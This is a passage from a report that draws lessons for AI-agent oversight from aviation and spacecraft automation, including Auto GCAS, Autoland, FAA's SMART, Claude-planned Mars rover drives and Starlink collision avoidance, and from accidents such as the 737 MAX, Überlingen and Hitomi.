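| SMART | Update forecasts and recommendations | New data on weather, schedules and traffic | FAA staff, who decide what to pass on |
| Claude's Mars route planning | Draft and revise a route | A request from engineers | Engineers, before they send the commands |
| Starlink collision avoidance | Move a satellite | A collision risk above a set threshold | SpaceX's ground staff |

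Only the Mars planner is close to an AI agent. SMART uses AI but takes no action, and the other three are automation with one narrow job each. They are still useful comparisons because their designers had to decide when software may act without human approval and how a person can stop it, and much the same questions apply to an agent.

### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, takes control of a fighter for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began using it on the F-16 in 2014 and later added it to the F-35. It mainly protects pilots who pass out in a hard turn or concentrate on a target and lose track of their altitude.

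The system constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. While the recovery path clears the ground, the system does nothing, even if the aircraft is diving at a hill. When the path is about to touch the margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.

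A rough calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose the fighter dives at *v* = 250 m/s, or about 490 knots. Gravity cancels roughly one of the five g, so the radius of the pull-up is

*r* = *v*² / 4*g* = 250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 m.

If the dive angle is *γ* and the aircraft needs *t* seconds to roll upright first, it loses about

*vt* sin *γ* + *r*(1 − cos *γ*).

With *t* = 1 second, that comes to about 340 m in a 30-degree dive and 1,000 m in a 60-degree dive. A fixed minimum height would therefore be too low for steep dives or too high for shallow ones.

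The system could act earlier, but fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. In the 30-degree dive, if it acted five seconds earlier, it would take over at about 965 m instead of 340 m. On every pass, it would take control from a pilot who meant to pull out at 600 m. Because pilots have little patience with false alarms, the developers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third.

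Because the system waits until the last moment, it also doesn't have to determine what the pilot intends. A conscious pilot who meant to recover would nearly always have started by then. The same approach would suit a monitor for an AI agent, because the monitor could act without regard to the agent's reasons, and only when the last safe option is about to be lost.

A late recovery leaves little room for error. If a damaged aircraft could pull only 4 g, it would lose about 70 m more altitude recovering from the 30-degree dive. The safety margin would have to cover both that extra loss and any error in the terrain map.

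The pilot can override an automatic recovery with a switch on the control stick. Because the pilot may be unconscious, the system has to proceed if there is no response. An unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, so this is one of the best cases for giving the pilot a veto rather than requiring approval.

During a training flight in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the F-16 fell into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, saw the danger in time but could only call on the radio for the student to recover. During those calls, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive.

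By 2019, Auto GCAS had saved eight pilots and seven F-16s. Public counts have since passed ten aircraft. The evidence for each save is fairly strong, because the flight data show an aircraft seconds from the ground and often a pilot who was not responding. The counts leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were unnecessary, so they do not give a success rate.

Auto GCAS is also one of the clearest examples of run-time assurance in service, with a human pilot in the role of the complex function. Replacing the pilot with an AI agent would change little about the physics of the recovery, but Auto GCAS might have to act more often, because an agent without a pilot's fear of hitting the ground could come to rely on it in ordinary flight.

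### Garmin Autoland

When nobody can fly the aircraft, Garmin Autoland selects an airport based on factors such as runway length, weather and fuel, then flies there, lands and stops on the runway. It sends radio messages to controllers and other pilots but cannot interpret their replies. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on a single-engine Piper.

A passenger or pilot can start it with a button. It can also start by itself, for instance after a loss of cabin pressure. A conscious pilot can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

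Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was flying from Aspen, Colorado, to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver when the cabin lost pressure. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on oxygen masks and Autoland engaged automatically. They could have disconnected it but left it on and watched it land the aircraft safely.

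Autoland broadcast automated radio messages that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had been conscious and able to fly. It said they had let Autoland continue because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also cited the system's "all-or-nothing" design.

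The pilots' choice seems sensible. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so feeling fine after a loss of pressure is weak evidence that a pilot is unimpaired. Autoland's trigger has the advantage of depending on cabin pressure instead of the pilot's judgement.

Autoland's all-or-nothing design is harder to defend when the crew is awake. They could let it do everything or take over completely, though they might have preferred to choose the runway and talk to the controller while it flew. But a system for passengers who have never flown has to be simple, and partial modes would give a frightened passenger more ways to make a mistake. An operator could give an agent both a single button for passengers and finer controls for pilots.

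Autoland had one standard explanation for its activation, and it was wrong. A controller who believes nobody on board can fly will clear the airspace, which is the safe response, but may also stop trying to reach the crew. An agent that reports an emergency should send what it has measured, such as "cabin pressure lost, no pilot input", separately from what it infers.

### SMART

The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) is meant to solve problems before aircraft take off by coordinating schedules and flight paths. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), an announcement of 22 June, names Air Space Intelligence as the contractor for SMART and for Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), the system to which SMART is an addition. FMDS is to become the main software at the national command centre, where managers balance traffic against the capacity of airports and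 airspace. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to Shepardson's Reuters report *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026).

SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and how many controllers are on shift. Its recommendations pass through several people before taking effect, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to the control facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to use them. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes the same chain.

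According to officials, SMART cannot send anything to an aircraft by itself. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, said it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to follow and direct traffic. It therefore makes recommendations and has no command authority.

*Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, an undated FAA fact sheet, describes a shared view of traffic for the FAA and aircraft operators, with forecasts that SMART updates through the day. These forecasts can influence people before anyone releases a recommendation. An airline that saw a wrong forecast could delay a flight on its own initiative. That would be inconvenient rather than dangerous, but many airlines might react to the same forecast at once.

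A controller may also experience a recommendation as an order once a local manager has accepted it. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress asked whether controllers can override a recommendation their managers have accepted, and how the FAA records such overrides.

The value of three stages of human review depends on whether each stage checks the recommendation afresh. If each stage independently catches 60% of bad recommendations, about 6% get through (0.4³). If the second and third stages assume that the specialists in Washington have done the checking, 40% get through. The lawmakers raised the same concern when they cited research on automation bias and warned that controllers are already overworked.

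#### What officials and critics say

Shepardson reported that Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" in October and said that controllers would always control the airspace. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford expected better tools to lead to better decisions. Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* that airlines had helped with the project and largely supported it, although some in the industry worried that it was not mature enough. The controllers' union, NATCA, told Daleo that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing the system.

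Most of the critics' questions concern how the FAA approved SMART. In their October letter, the lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed and signed its usual safety risk assessment, and whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all.

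Another question was whether the FAA treats SMART as "high-impact" AI. A White House memorandum classifies AI used in traffic control systems as high-impact and requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. The FAA's fact sheet calls SMART a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. A planning tool has less direct power than a control system, but it affects how much traffic reaches each controller, so the testing it needs should not depend on the label alone.

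Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer still signed the letter asking the FAA to pause the system.

#### From three airports to the whole country

The FAA started using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington. Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but the FAA announced the national expansion after 50 days, on 10 November. SMART now covers the airspace of all 22 en route control centres. The FAA did not answer questions about testing and training in its announcement.

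By then, the FAA credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The start is promising, but the figures cover only the flights that changed route. Judging the recommendations would also require knowing how many of them the managers rejected and what planners would have done without SMART.

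Three days after the expansion, a failure in the FAA's telecommunications network led to a nationwide ground stop of more than four hours. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in ageing equipment. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash.

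Duffy said SMART could not have contributed, because it has no connection to the control systems. If the separation is complete, this is a strong argument regardless of how well SMART's models work. Keeping an AI system's credentials away from the systems that issue commands lets investigators rule it out after a failure by checking its connections, without reconstructing its reasoning.

Even with this separation, an outage of SMART carries some risk. The FAA hopes the system will make fuller use of existing airspace and create room for new operators. If schedules come to depend on that extra capacity, staff could lose SMART on a day with more flights than they can plan by hand. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats asked the FAA on 24 November for its outage safeguards and for proof that it had validated the system before the expansion.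 They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace, and asked for a reply by 30 November.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

Of these cases, Claude's planning of two routes for the Perseverance rover is the closest to the work of an AI agent. Claude drew a route, criticised it, revised it and wrote the commands, but had no power to send them.

NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic describe the work in roughly this order:

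1. Engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed images from a camera orbiting Mars, together with data on the slope of the ground. It looked for hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It built a path from ten-metre segments, reviewed the path and suggested changes to its own waypoints, the fixed points that the rover drives to in turn.
4. It wrote the route in Rover Markup Language, the format that the rover's planners use.
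5. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, including the rover's projected positions.
6. They made small edits and sent the commands to Mars over the Deep Space Network.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December.

NASA JPL's statement that the AI created the route without input from human route planners applies to the first draft, which the rover's drivers later changed, according to Anthropic. One stretch passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

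The review was useful partly because the reviewers had ground images that Claude lacked. A second copy of Claude with the same orbital images might well have approved the original route. The obvious next step is to give Claude the ground images too, which would improve its drafts but reduce how much the reviewers know that Claude doesn't. An operator might then withhold some data from Claude for use in the review, or have the simulator use a terrain model from another source.

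The simulation's half a million variables allow a very thorough check of whether the commands suit the rover and where they would take it, but all of them depend on the simulated ground. If the terrain model shows firm soil where there is loose sand, the simulated rover will drive across that area without trouble.

Once the rover sets off, nobody on Earth can supervise it closely. The drive on 10 December took two and a half hours, at an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. With a signal delay of twenty minutes each way, the rover would travel around 65 metres after a problem appeared in its data before an order to stop could reach it, even if the radio link were open throughout.

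During that time, safety depends on the rover's own software. Its AutoNav system uses the rover's cameras to steer around obstacles between waypoints. A NASA JPL animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing several short paths ahead. AutoNav can detect nearby rocks that an orbital image may miss, but it cannot plan far ahead, so it could follow a clear path into a dead end. Claude's job was to choose a longer-range route that avoids dead ends.

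Claude, the engineers, the simulator and AutoNav therefore all contributed to the safe arrivals. Anthropic says the engineers' edits were minor, but a small change to a route can determine whether a rover drives on firm ground or into a sand trap. Engineers could assess Claude's contribution by running its unedited routes in the simulator alongside routes by human planners and counting how often each needs correction.

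The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve the time they spend planning routes. This is a good use of an agent with very little authority, because most of the benefit comes from drafting the routes, and the operator still makes the final decision.

### Starlink collision avoidance

SpaceX lets its Starlink satellites avoid collisions without waiting for a person to approve each manoeuvre. The company receives predictions of close approaches from tracking services and passes them to the satellites. If the probability of a collision is above a threshold, a satellite plans and carries out an avoidance manoeuvre. Ground staff can intervene, and SpaceX can switch off automatic avoidance for a particular encounter.

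The manoeuvres are usually small. Changing a satellite's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 1.3 km along its orbit after 12 hours. The satellite can make such a change with its low-thrust electric engine and reverse it later, using a little propellant.

Every six months, SpaceX reports its satellites' manoeuvres to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses the network. It reported 25,299 between December 2022 and May 2023 and 144,404 between December 2024 and May 2025. The total for 2025 was about 300,000. With an average of around 8,000 satellites in orbit, that is roughly one manoeuvre per satellite every ten days.

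The number of Starlink satellites roughly doubled in those two years, and SpaceX also made its threshold for maneuvering much stricter, so the almost sixfold rise in maneuvers does not show an equal rise in danger. Many operators act when the probability of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000. SpaceX first used 1 in 100,000 and had lowered this to about 3 in 10 million by 2025. Its satellites now move for many encounters that would not have met the earlier threshold.

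At such a low threshold, nearly every manoeuvre is unnecessary in hindsight. If all 300,000 encounters had been exactly at the threshold, the expected number of collisions without any manoeuvres would have been

300,000 × 3 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.09.

Many encounters were riskier than that, so the system may well have prevented a collision. If the average probability was 1 in 100,000, it prevented about three. The Air Force can identify aircraft that Auto GCAS saved, but nobody knows which satellites this system saved. No Starlink satellite is known to have collided with another operator's satellite through 2025, but this is modest evidence that the individual decisions were good.

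The numbers are also why SpaceX does not have a person approve each manoeuvre. Its satellites made more than 800 a day in 2025. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 205 hours of work a day, or 26 people on eight-hour shifts. SpaceX could afford the staff, but they would probably never see a case in which their judgement prevented a collision, and they would soon start approving everything. Because these manoeuvres are small, frequent and mostly reversible, a limit set in advance is better protection than individual approval.

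#### When both satellites move

A satellite's manoeuvre is safe only if the other satellite does what the software expects. Suppose satellite A, operated by SpaceX, will pass 100 metres above satellite B. If A climbs by 400 metres, the gap grows to 500 metres. If B's operator also raises B by 400 metres without telling SpaceX, the gap returns to 100 metres and both satellites have used fuel, even though each operator followed a sensible rule.

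When two aircraft carry the current collision avoidance system, the units exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. Satellites have no universal equivalent, and their operators often coordinate by email or telephone.

Agreeing in advance on which spacecraft will move is simpler than deciding during an encounter. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, the Starlink satellite moves and NASA's spacecraft normally stays on course. The same year, OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off automatic avoidance on one Starlink satellite so that OneWeb could steer its own satellite past it. SpaceX disputed OneWeb's account of how dangerous the encounter was. Either way, the manual solution depended on the two companies reaching each other in time.

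Starlink's automated collision avoidance works less well with operators who do not share their plans. SpaceX has described an encounter in late 2025 in which it expected another operator's satellite to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred, and the expected distance fell to about 60 metres. SpaceX says its tracking system detected the change and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour.

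That case favours automation, since a team that plans its manoeuvres three days ahead would have struggled to respond. But if fast software had also controlled the other satellite, the two might have kept reacting to each other's course changes until there was no time left. A rate limit would slow such a cycle but would not determine which satellite should hold its course. The operators need a shared rule for that, such as one that sets which satellite has priority and a time after which neither may change its plan except in an emergency. NASA and SpaceX have worked on automatic coordination of this kind, using NASA's small Starling satellites.

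SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths, including planned manoeuvres, so that others can take them into account. An AI agent that moves a vehicle in shared space should do the same. Its own operator may be able to predict its actions from its logs and limits, but other operators can rely only on what it announces.

### What service records can show

A service record is the best evidence that a system works outside the laboratory, and it often includes situations that no test covered. For example, probably no Autoland test was designed around two healthy pilots who decide to let it land. The record also shows how people use a system in their work, such as whether pilots leave it switched on.

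How much a record proves depends on the number of uses. At the 95% confidence level, one successful emergency landing is compatible with any success rate above 5%, and two successful drives are compatible with any rate above 22%. Confidence in Autoland comes mainly from its design and testing, and the Colorado landing adds little to it. Starlink satellites have made many manoeuvres, but so few of the encounters would have ended in a collision without one that even a very large number provides little evidence about the worst cases.

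The organisation that runs or sells a system usually chooses what to publish about it. The FAA reported the time SMART saved, and Anthropic described a successful demonstration of its own model. This does not make the figures wrong. SpaceX, by contrast, must report its manoeuvre counts to a regulator, and an operator of AI agents could accept a similar duty. The most useful report would include refused recommendations, overrides, false activations and cases where the system should have acted but did not.

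The larger problem is that regulators and operators accepted Auto GCAS, Autoland and Starlink's collision avoidance largely because they were narrow enough to test. Auto GCAS has one basic manoeuvre, Autoland works only in an emergency, and a Starlink satellite makes small changes to its own orbit. Claude's Mars routes were less predictable, but the engineers kept the power to send commands. Even the agent that Mousist ran on the International Space Station could change only one number. These successes are weak evidence of how an agent with broad authority to reroute traffic or command a spacecraft would perform, because nobody has let such an agent build up a record.

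A comparison of these systems cannot prove that narrow limits made them safe, because they also had careful developers and long testing, and some did tasks that conventional software handles well. Isolating the effect of the limits would require similar systems with looser limits, and responsible operators are unlikely to run that experiment with people on board.

An operator can collect some of the missing evidence in "shadow mode", where the agent works on live data but its commands have no effect. The operator compares those commands with what people did and examines the differences. An agent that plans reroutes could run this way for a year and produce thousands of decisions, including some in weather that no test designer thought of. But the aircraft would follow the people's decisions, so the operator would not see how traffic, pilots and controllers respond to the agent's decisions.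 The operator could then let the agent carry out one kind of action at a time, starting with those that are easy to reverse, and treat each new kind as having no record yet.

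## What accident and incident investigations found

Accident investigators study what went badly wrong, often with recorded data, wreckage and interviews, while service records mostly describe systems when they worked. The six systems in these cases were not AI agents, but each had some of the protections an operator would give one, such as a cap on each action, automatic recovery or a backup computer. In five of the six cases, those protections were inadequate.

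### Repeated trim on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It acted when a sensor showed that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor. More than twenty times, MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots trimmed it back up. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. Ethiopia's transport minister told Africanews (2022) that MCAS repeatedly pitched the nose down until the pilot lost control. The crash killed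 157 people.

Each MCAS activation could move the tail by at most 2.5 degrees, about half of its nose-down travel, but there was no limit on the total movement across activations. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column. If the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

Suppose the pilots undo 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement. The tail then moves a net half a degree per cycle, or 4 degrees over eight cycles. If each cycle takes 20 seconds, this happens in less than three minutes, without any single activation exceeding its limit.

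The pilots' corrections also reset MCAS, so after each one it could move the stabilizer by its full limit again. An AI agent's gate should instead reduce the agent's authority when a supervisor keeps undoing the same action, because the supervisor probably thinks the agent is wrong. The gate could withdraw permission for that action after the second reversal.

*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigators KNKT, found that MCAS, a system Boeing had not disclosed to pilots, got its data from only one sensor, which was faulty. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had similar trouble, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but the defect report was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. The report listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy, and concluded that Boeing's part in the disaster would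 not have caused it without the other factors.

Investigators disagreed about the second Boeing 737 Max crash. The Ethiopian final report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its own comments after the Ethiopian investigators left them out of the report (NTSB, 2022). The NTSB objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and French investigators joined in the criticism.

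Better training might have saved the aircraft if the American and French investigators are right, but probably not if the Ethiopian investigators are. A cumulative limit and a second sensor would have helped in either case, which is a good reason to fix the design without waiting for the dispute to be resolved.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never commands more than the pilots can override with the control column. MCAS stays off when the sensors disagree because two readings alone cannot show which sensor is wrong. This is acceptable because crews can fly the aircraft normally without MCAS. An agent that keeps a drone in the air could not switch itself off in the same way, so it would need a third source of data to settle the disagreement.

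### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had valid clearances. The controller at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service responsible for that airspace, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend.

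The 757's crew followed their system, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) includes a transcript of the last minute. One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system "says 'climb'", and another replied that the controller "is guiding us down". Eight seconds before the collision, the system issued an instruction to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board both.

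The collision avoidance system's plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. Only one did, so both aircraft descended, and the 757 would have been safer staying level. A coordinated plan can therefore be worse than no plan if one participant takes orders from someone else. The same applies when two agents negotiate a manoeuvre and a supervisor can overrule one of them without the other knowing.

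The controller did not know what the system had advised, because his screen did not show it, and he repeated his order to descend. By the time the 757's crew reported their descent by radio, the aircraft were seconds apart.

The German report on the Ueberlingen collision, as FlightGlobal quotes it, says pilots have "only one procedure" after a collision avoidance advisory, which is to follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's instruction. The system's designers had intended this, but ICAO's rules were ambiguous, and national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The investigators criticised Skyguide, the air traffic control company, most widely, and it accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

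Ambiguity about whether pilots should follow a controller or the collision avoidance system caused an accident in January 2001. A Japanese crew received opposite instructions from the two and followed the controller. Their aircraft narrowly missed another, but the last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. ICAO has since made clear that the system's advisory takes priority over the controller's instruction.

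An AI agent on the flight deck or at the controller's desk would be one more source of instructions. The operator needs to rank all the sources before the first flight and make sure everyone who may receive an instruction knows the ranking. Anyone who is overruled also has to know at once. For instance, if an onboard agent starts to follow a collision advisory, the controller's screen should show this so that the controller does not repeat an order the aircraft will not follow.

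### The Predator B near Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft, along the Mexican border. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent controlled its camera from the other.

The same lever had different functions on the two consoles. On the camera console, its middle position locked the camera's iris, and operators usually left it there. On the console used to fly the aircraft, the middle position cut off fuel to the engine.

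The pilot's screen froze, so the pilot decided to fly from the camera console instead. The checklist said to match the controls on the two consoles first, but the pilot was in a hurry and did not use it. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the recorded times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever registers in the stop position |
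| 03:33:01 | A warning shows that the engine is out |
| 03:35:03 | The ground station loses all telemetry and video |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot had about two minutes to work out what was wrong. The warning for an engine failure sounded the same as the warning for every other fault, and a technician who heard it thought it meant a lost satellite link. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why.

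The operators then cut the radio link to start the aircraft's lost-link plan, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route. With its engine stopped, the aircraft could not climb. To save its battery, it shut off electrical equipment, including the satellite link that was its second means of control. The automatic ignition, which might have restarted the engine, worked only if the satellite system was on. The aircraft soon sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, so turning the radio link back on no longer helped.

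While that link worked, somebody could still have moved the lever forward, though the engine might not have restarted. But giving up control before anyone had found the fault was a poor choice, because the lost-link plan was meant for an aircraft whose only problem was a lost link.

The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt, according to NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007). Controllers had expected the aircraft to fly the same high route as in earlier lost-link events. The pilot had not told them which plan it would follow, although the rules required the pilot to do so. When the aircraft's transponder signal disappeared, the controller sensibly closed the airspace from 15,000 feet down to the ground.

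The plan included no landing, so even with a working engine the aircraft would have flown its route until the link returned or the fuel ran out. A contractor had picked the waypoints using satellite pictures from a website, some up to three years old, and nobody had used another method to check that there were no houses underneath.

The NTSB gave two probable causes, the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. The pilot had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours and was approved to fly it only with an instructor in the ground station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. Most of the pilot's drone experience was on an earlier model without this lever.

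The frozen screens were among the contributing factors. The ground station's log listed 16 since 12 December, about one every eight days, and nobody had found the cause. Staff had got used to working around a fault that made the risky handover necessary.

The written procedure required the levers to match before control was transferred, but nothing enforced it. Software could have compared the two consoles and refused the transfer until they agreed. Any handover between an agent and a person, or between an old and a new version of an agent, should include the same check, so that both sides agree on the position of every control before authority passes. The NTSB's 22 recommendations included preventing accidental engine shutdowns and providing a way to restart the engine during a lost-link flight.

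### Hitomi's safe hold

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray telescope that cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*. It broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japanese space agency JAXA, traces the loss to a false reading that started a slow rotation and to an automatic recovery that made the rotation much faster.

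Hitomi used gyroscopes to measure its rotation. Gyroscopes respond quickly, but their readings drift slightly, so the software corrected them using a star tracker, a camera that recognises stars. At about 04:10, after the satellite had turned to a new target, the star tracker started up but stopped almost at once. This left the software with far too high an estimate of the gyroscopes' drift, which further star readings would normally have corrected soon afterwards.

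The software now calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour, although the satellite was still. To counter this rotation, the software sped up the reaction wheels, heavy wheels that turn the spacecraft as they spin, which made the satellite start rotating.

The star tracker recovered about four minutes later. By then the software's idea of where Hitomi was pointing was wrong by about

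21.7 × 4 / 60 ≈ 1.4 degrees.

Designers had told the software to ignore the star tracker if it differed from the gyroscope-based estimate by more than one degree, because they expected occasional noise from the star tracker and considered the gyroscopes fairly accurate. The software therefore kept rejecting the star tracker's correct readings. Ignoring a sensor that disagrees with the current estimate is reasonable for a stray reading, but several minutes of steady disagreement is a reason to doubt the estimate too.

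Hitomi also had a sun sensor that could have revealed that the satellite was turning away from the Sun. Designers left it out of the fault check because its accurate field of view was 20 degrees, while the satellite could normally point up to 30 degrees from the Sun. Using the sensor might have triggered unnecessary safe modes and reduced observing time. The check instead relied on the software's estimate of the Sun's position, which was wrong for the same reason as its other estimates.

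JAXA relied on ground staff to notice when the software kept rejecting the star tracker, but it had not explained the procedure to them well enough. The satellite was in contact with ground stations three times that morning while it was turning, starting at 05:49. The data showed that its orientation was wrong and that it had low power in sunlight. Staff had more than four hours to act before the thrusters fired, but only about 38 minutes of contact.

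Meanwhile, the reaction wheels approached their limit. Shortly after 10:04, the software stopped using them and switched to its safe hold, which uses thrusters to stop any rotation and point the solar panels at the Sun. This design was sound in principle, but some of the thruster settings had the wrong sign. When the software commanded thrust in one direction, the thrusters pushed in the other, and the satellite spun faster.

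JAXA estimates that Hitomi broke up at about 10:37. The original fault had left the satellite turning about once every 17 hours, but the recovery did far more damage. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would snap off at around 150 degrees a second, about 25,000 times faster than the original rotation.

Hitomi had carried the wrong thruster settings for 27 days. Its operators had recalculated the settings after launch because extending a long boom changed the distribution of the spacecraft's mass. An employee of a support company copied numbers by hand from one software tool into another, without knowing that the second tool needed negative numbers entered as positive ones. The tools had no manual, and the employee had never done this task before.

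A simulator would probably have revealed the mistake. The employee asked a colleague to run it but did not make clear that the new settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA then ordered the upload without confirming that the test had taken place. Hitomi normally turned with its reaction wheels, so the error stayed hidden until the safe hold needed the thrusters.

JAXA concluded that the project had set detailed requirements for good observations but few for safety. Project managers were also responsible for the scientific results, which left too little oversight of the satellite's safety.

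Operators can draw two fairly direct rules for AI agents from this. First, an agent should have no permission to change a safe state, and any such change needs stricter checks than an ordinary command because nobody will notice a mistake until the vehicle depends on that state. Second, a recovery needs its own simple monitor, which should, for example, stop the thrusters if the vehicle spins faster after several seconds of braking.

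### Voyager 2's antenna

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands turned the antenna of NASA's Voyager 2 two degrees away from Earth. Pasadena Now reported JPL's statement that the spacecraft could no longer receive instructions or get its data back to Earth. Voyager 2 was about 12.3 billion miles away, so the centre of the antenna's beam missed Earth by about 430 million miles.

The spacecraft had a fallback that required no command. It resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointed at Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October. If the reset worked, engineers expected to lose at most 86 days of contact.

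By 1 August, NASA's Deep Space Network had detected Voyager's carrier signal, which was too faint to contain readable data but confirmed that the spacecraft was still operating. The programme manager, Suzanne Dodd, did not have much hope that a command would get through, according to OPB's *Earth to Voyager* (2023), but the team planned to try several times to recover the spacecraft before October.

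The antenna in Canberra then sent what NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) calls an interstellar "shout", telling the spacecraft to turn its antenna back to Earth. The signal took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the team waited 37 hours to learn the result. Voyager began returning data again on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

Voyager's scheduled reset realigns the antenna on a set date whether or not there is a problem. Its advantage over most automatic recoveries is that it does not depend on detecting a fault. Hitomi's software did not act on the spacecraft's wrong orientation because it could not detect the error. The reset does little harm when the antenna is already aligned, and it limits how long a pointing error can last.

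The command from the ground ended this outage before the reset was needed. The reset's long use in ordinary operation is better evidence that it works. An operator could give an agent a similar reset, for instance by returning all its settings to an approved version every night. The schedule would have to be outside the agent's control, because a mistaken command that also cancelled the reset could make the mistake permanent.

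In its public updates, NASA explains the recovery but not how the wrong command passed its checks. The updates are therefore useful evidence about the fallback but of little help in working out how to prevent the mistake.

### Two flight-plan computers with the same fault

The NATS failure of 28 August 2023 began when a single flight plan stopped both computers that process such plans, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel of outside experts. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, met all the international rules.

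The software had to find the points where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. EUROCONTROL had added waypoints to the plan, and the software would accept an exit point only if it was also in the plan the airline had filed. It rejected two candidates for this reason, then checked Deauville, in France, whose code is DVL. Deauville was not in the filed plan either, but the plan did include Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.

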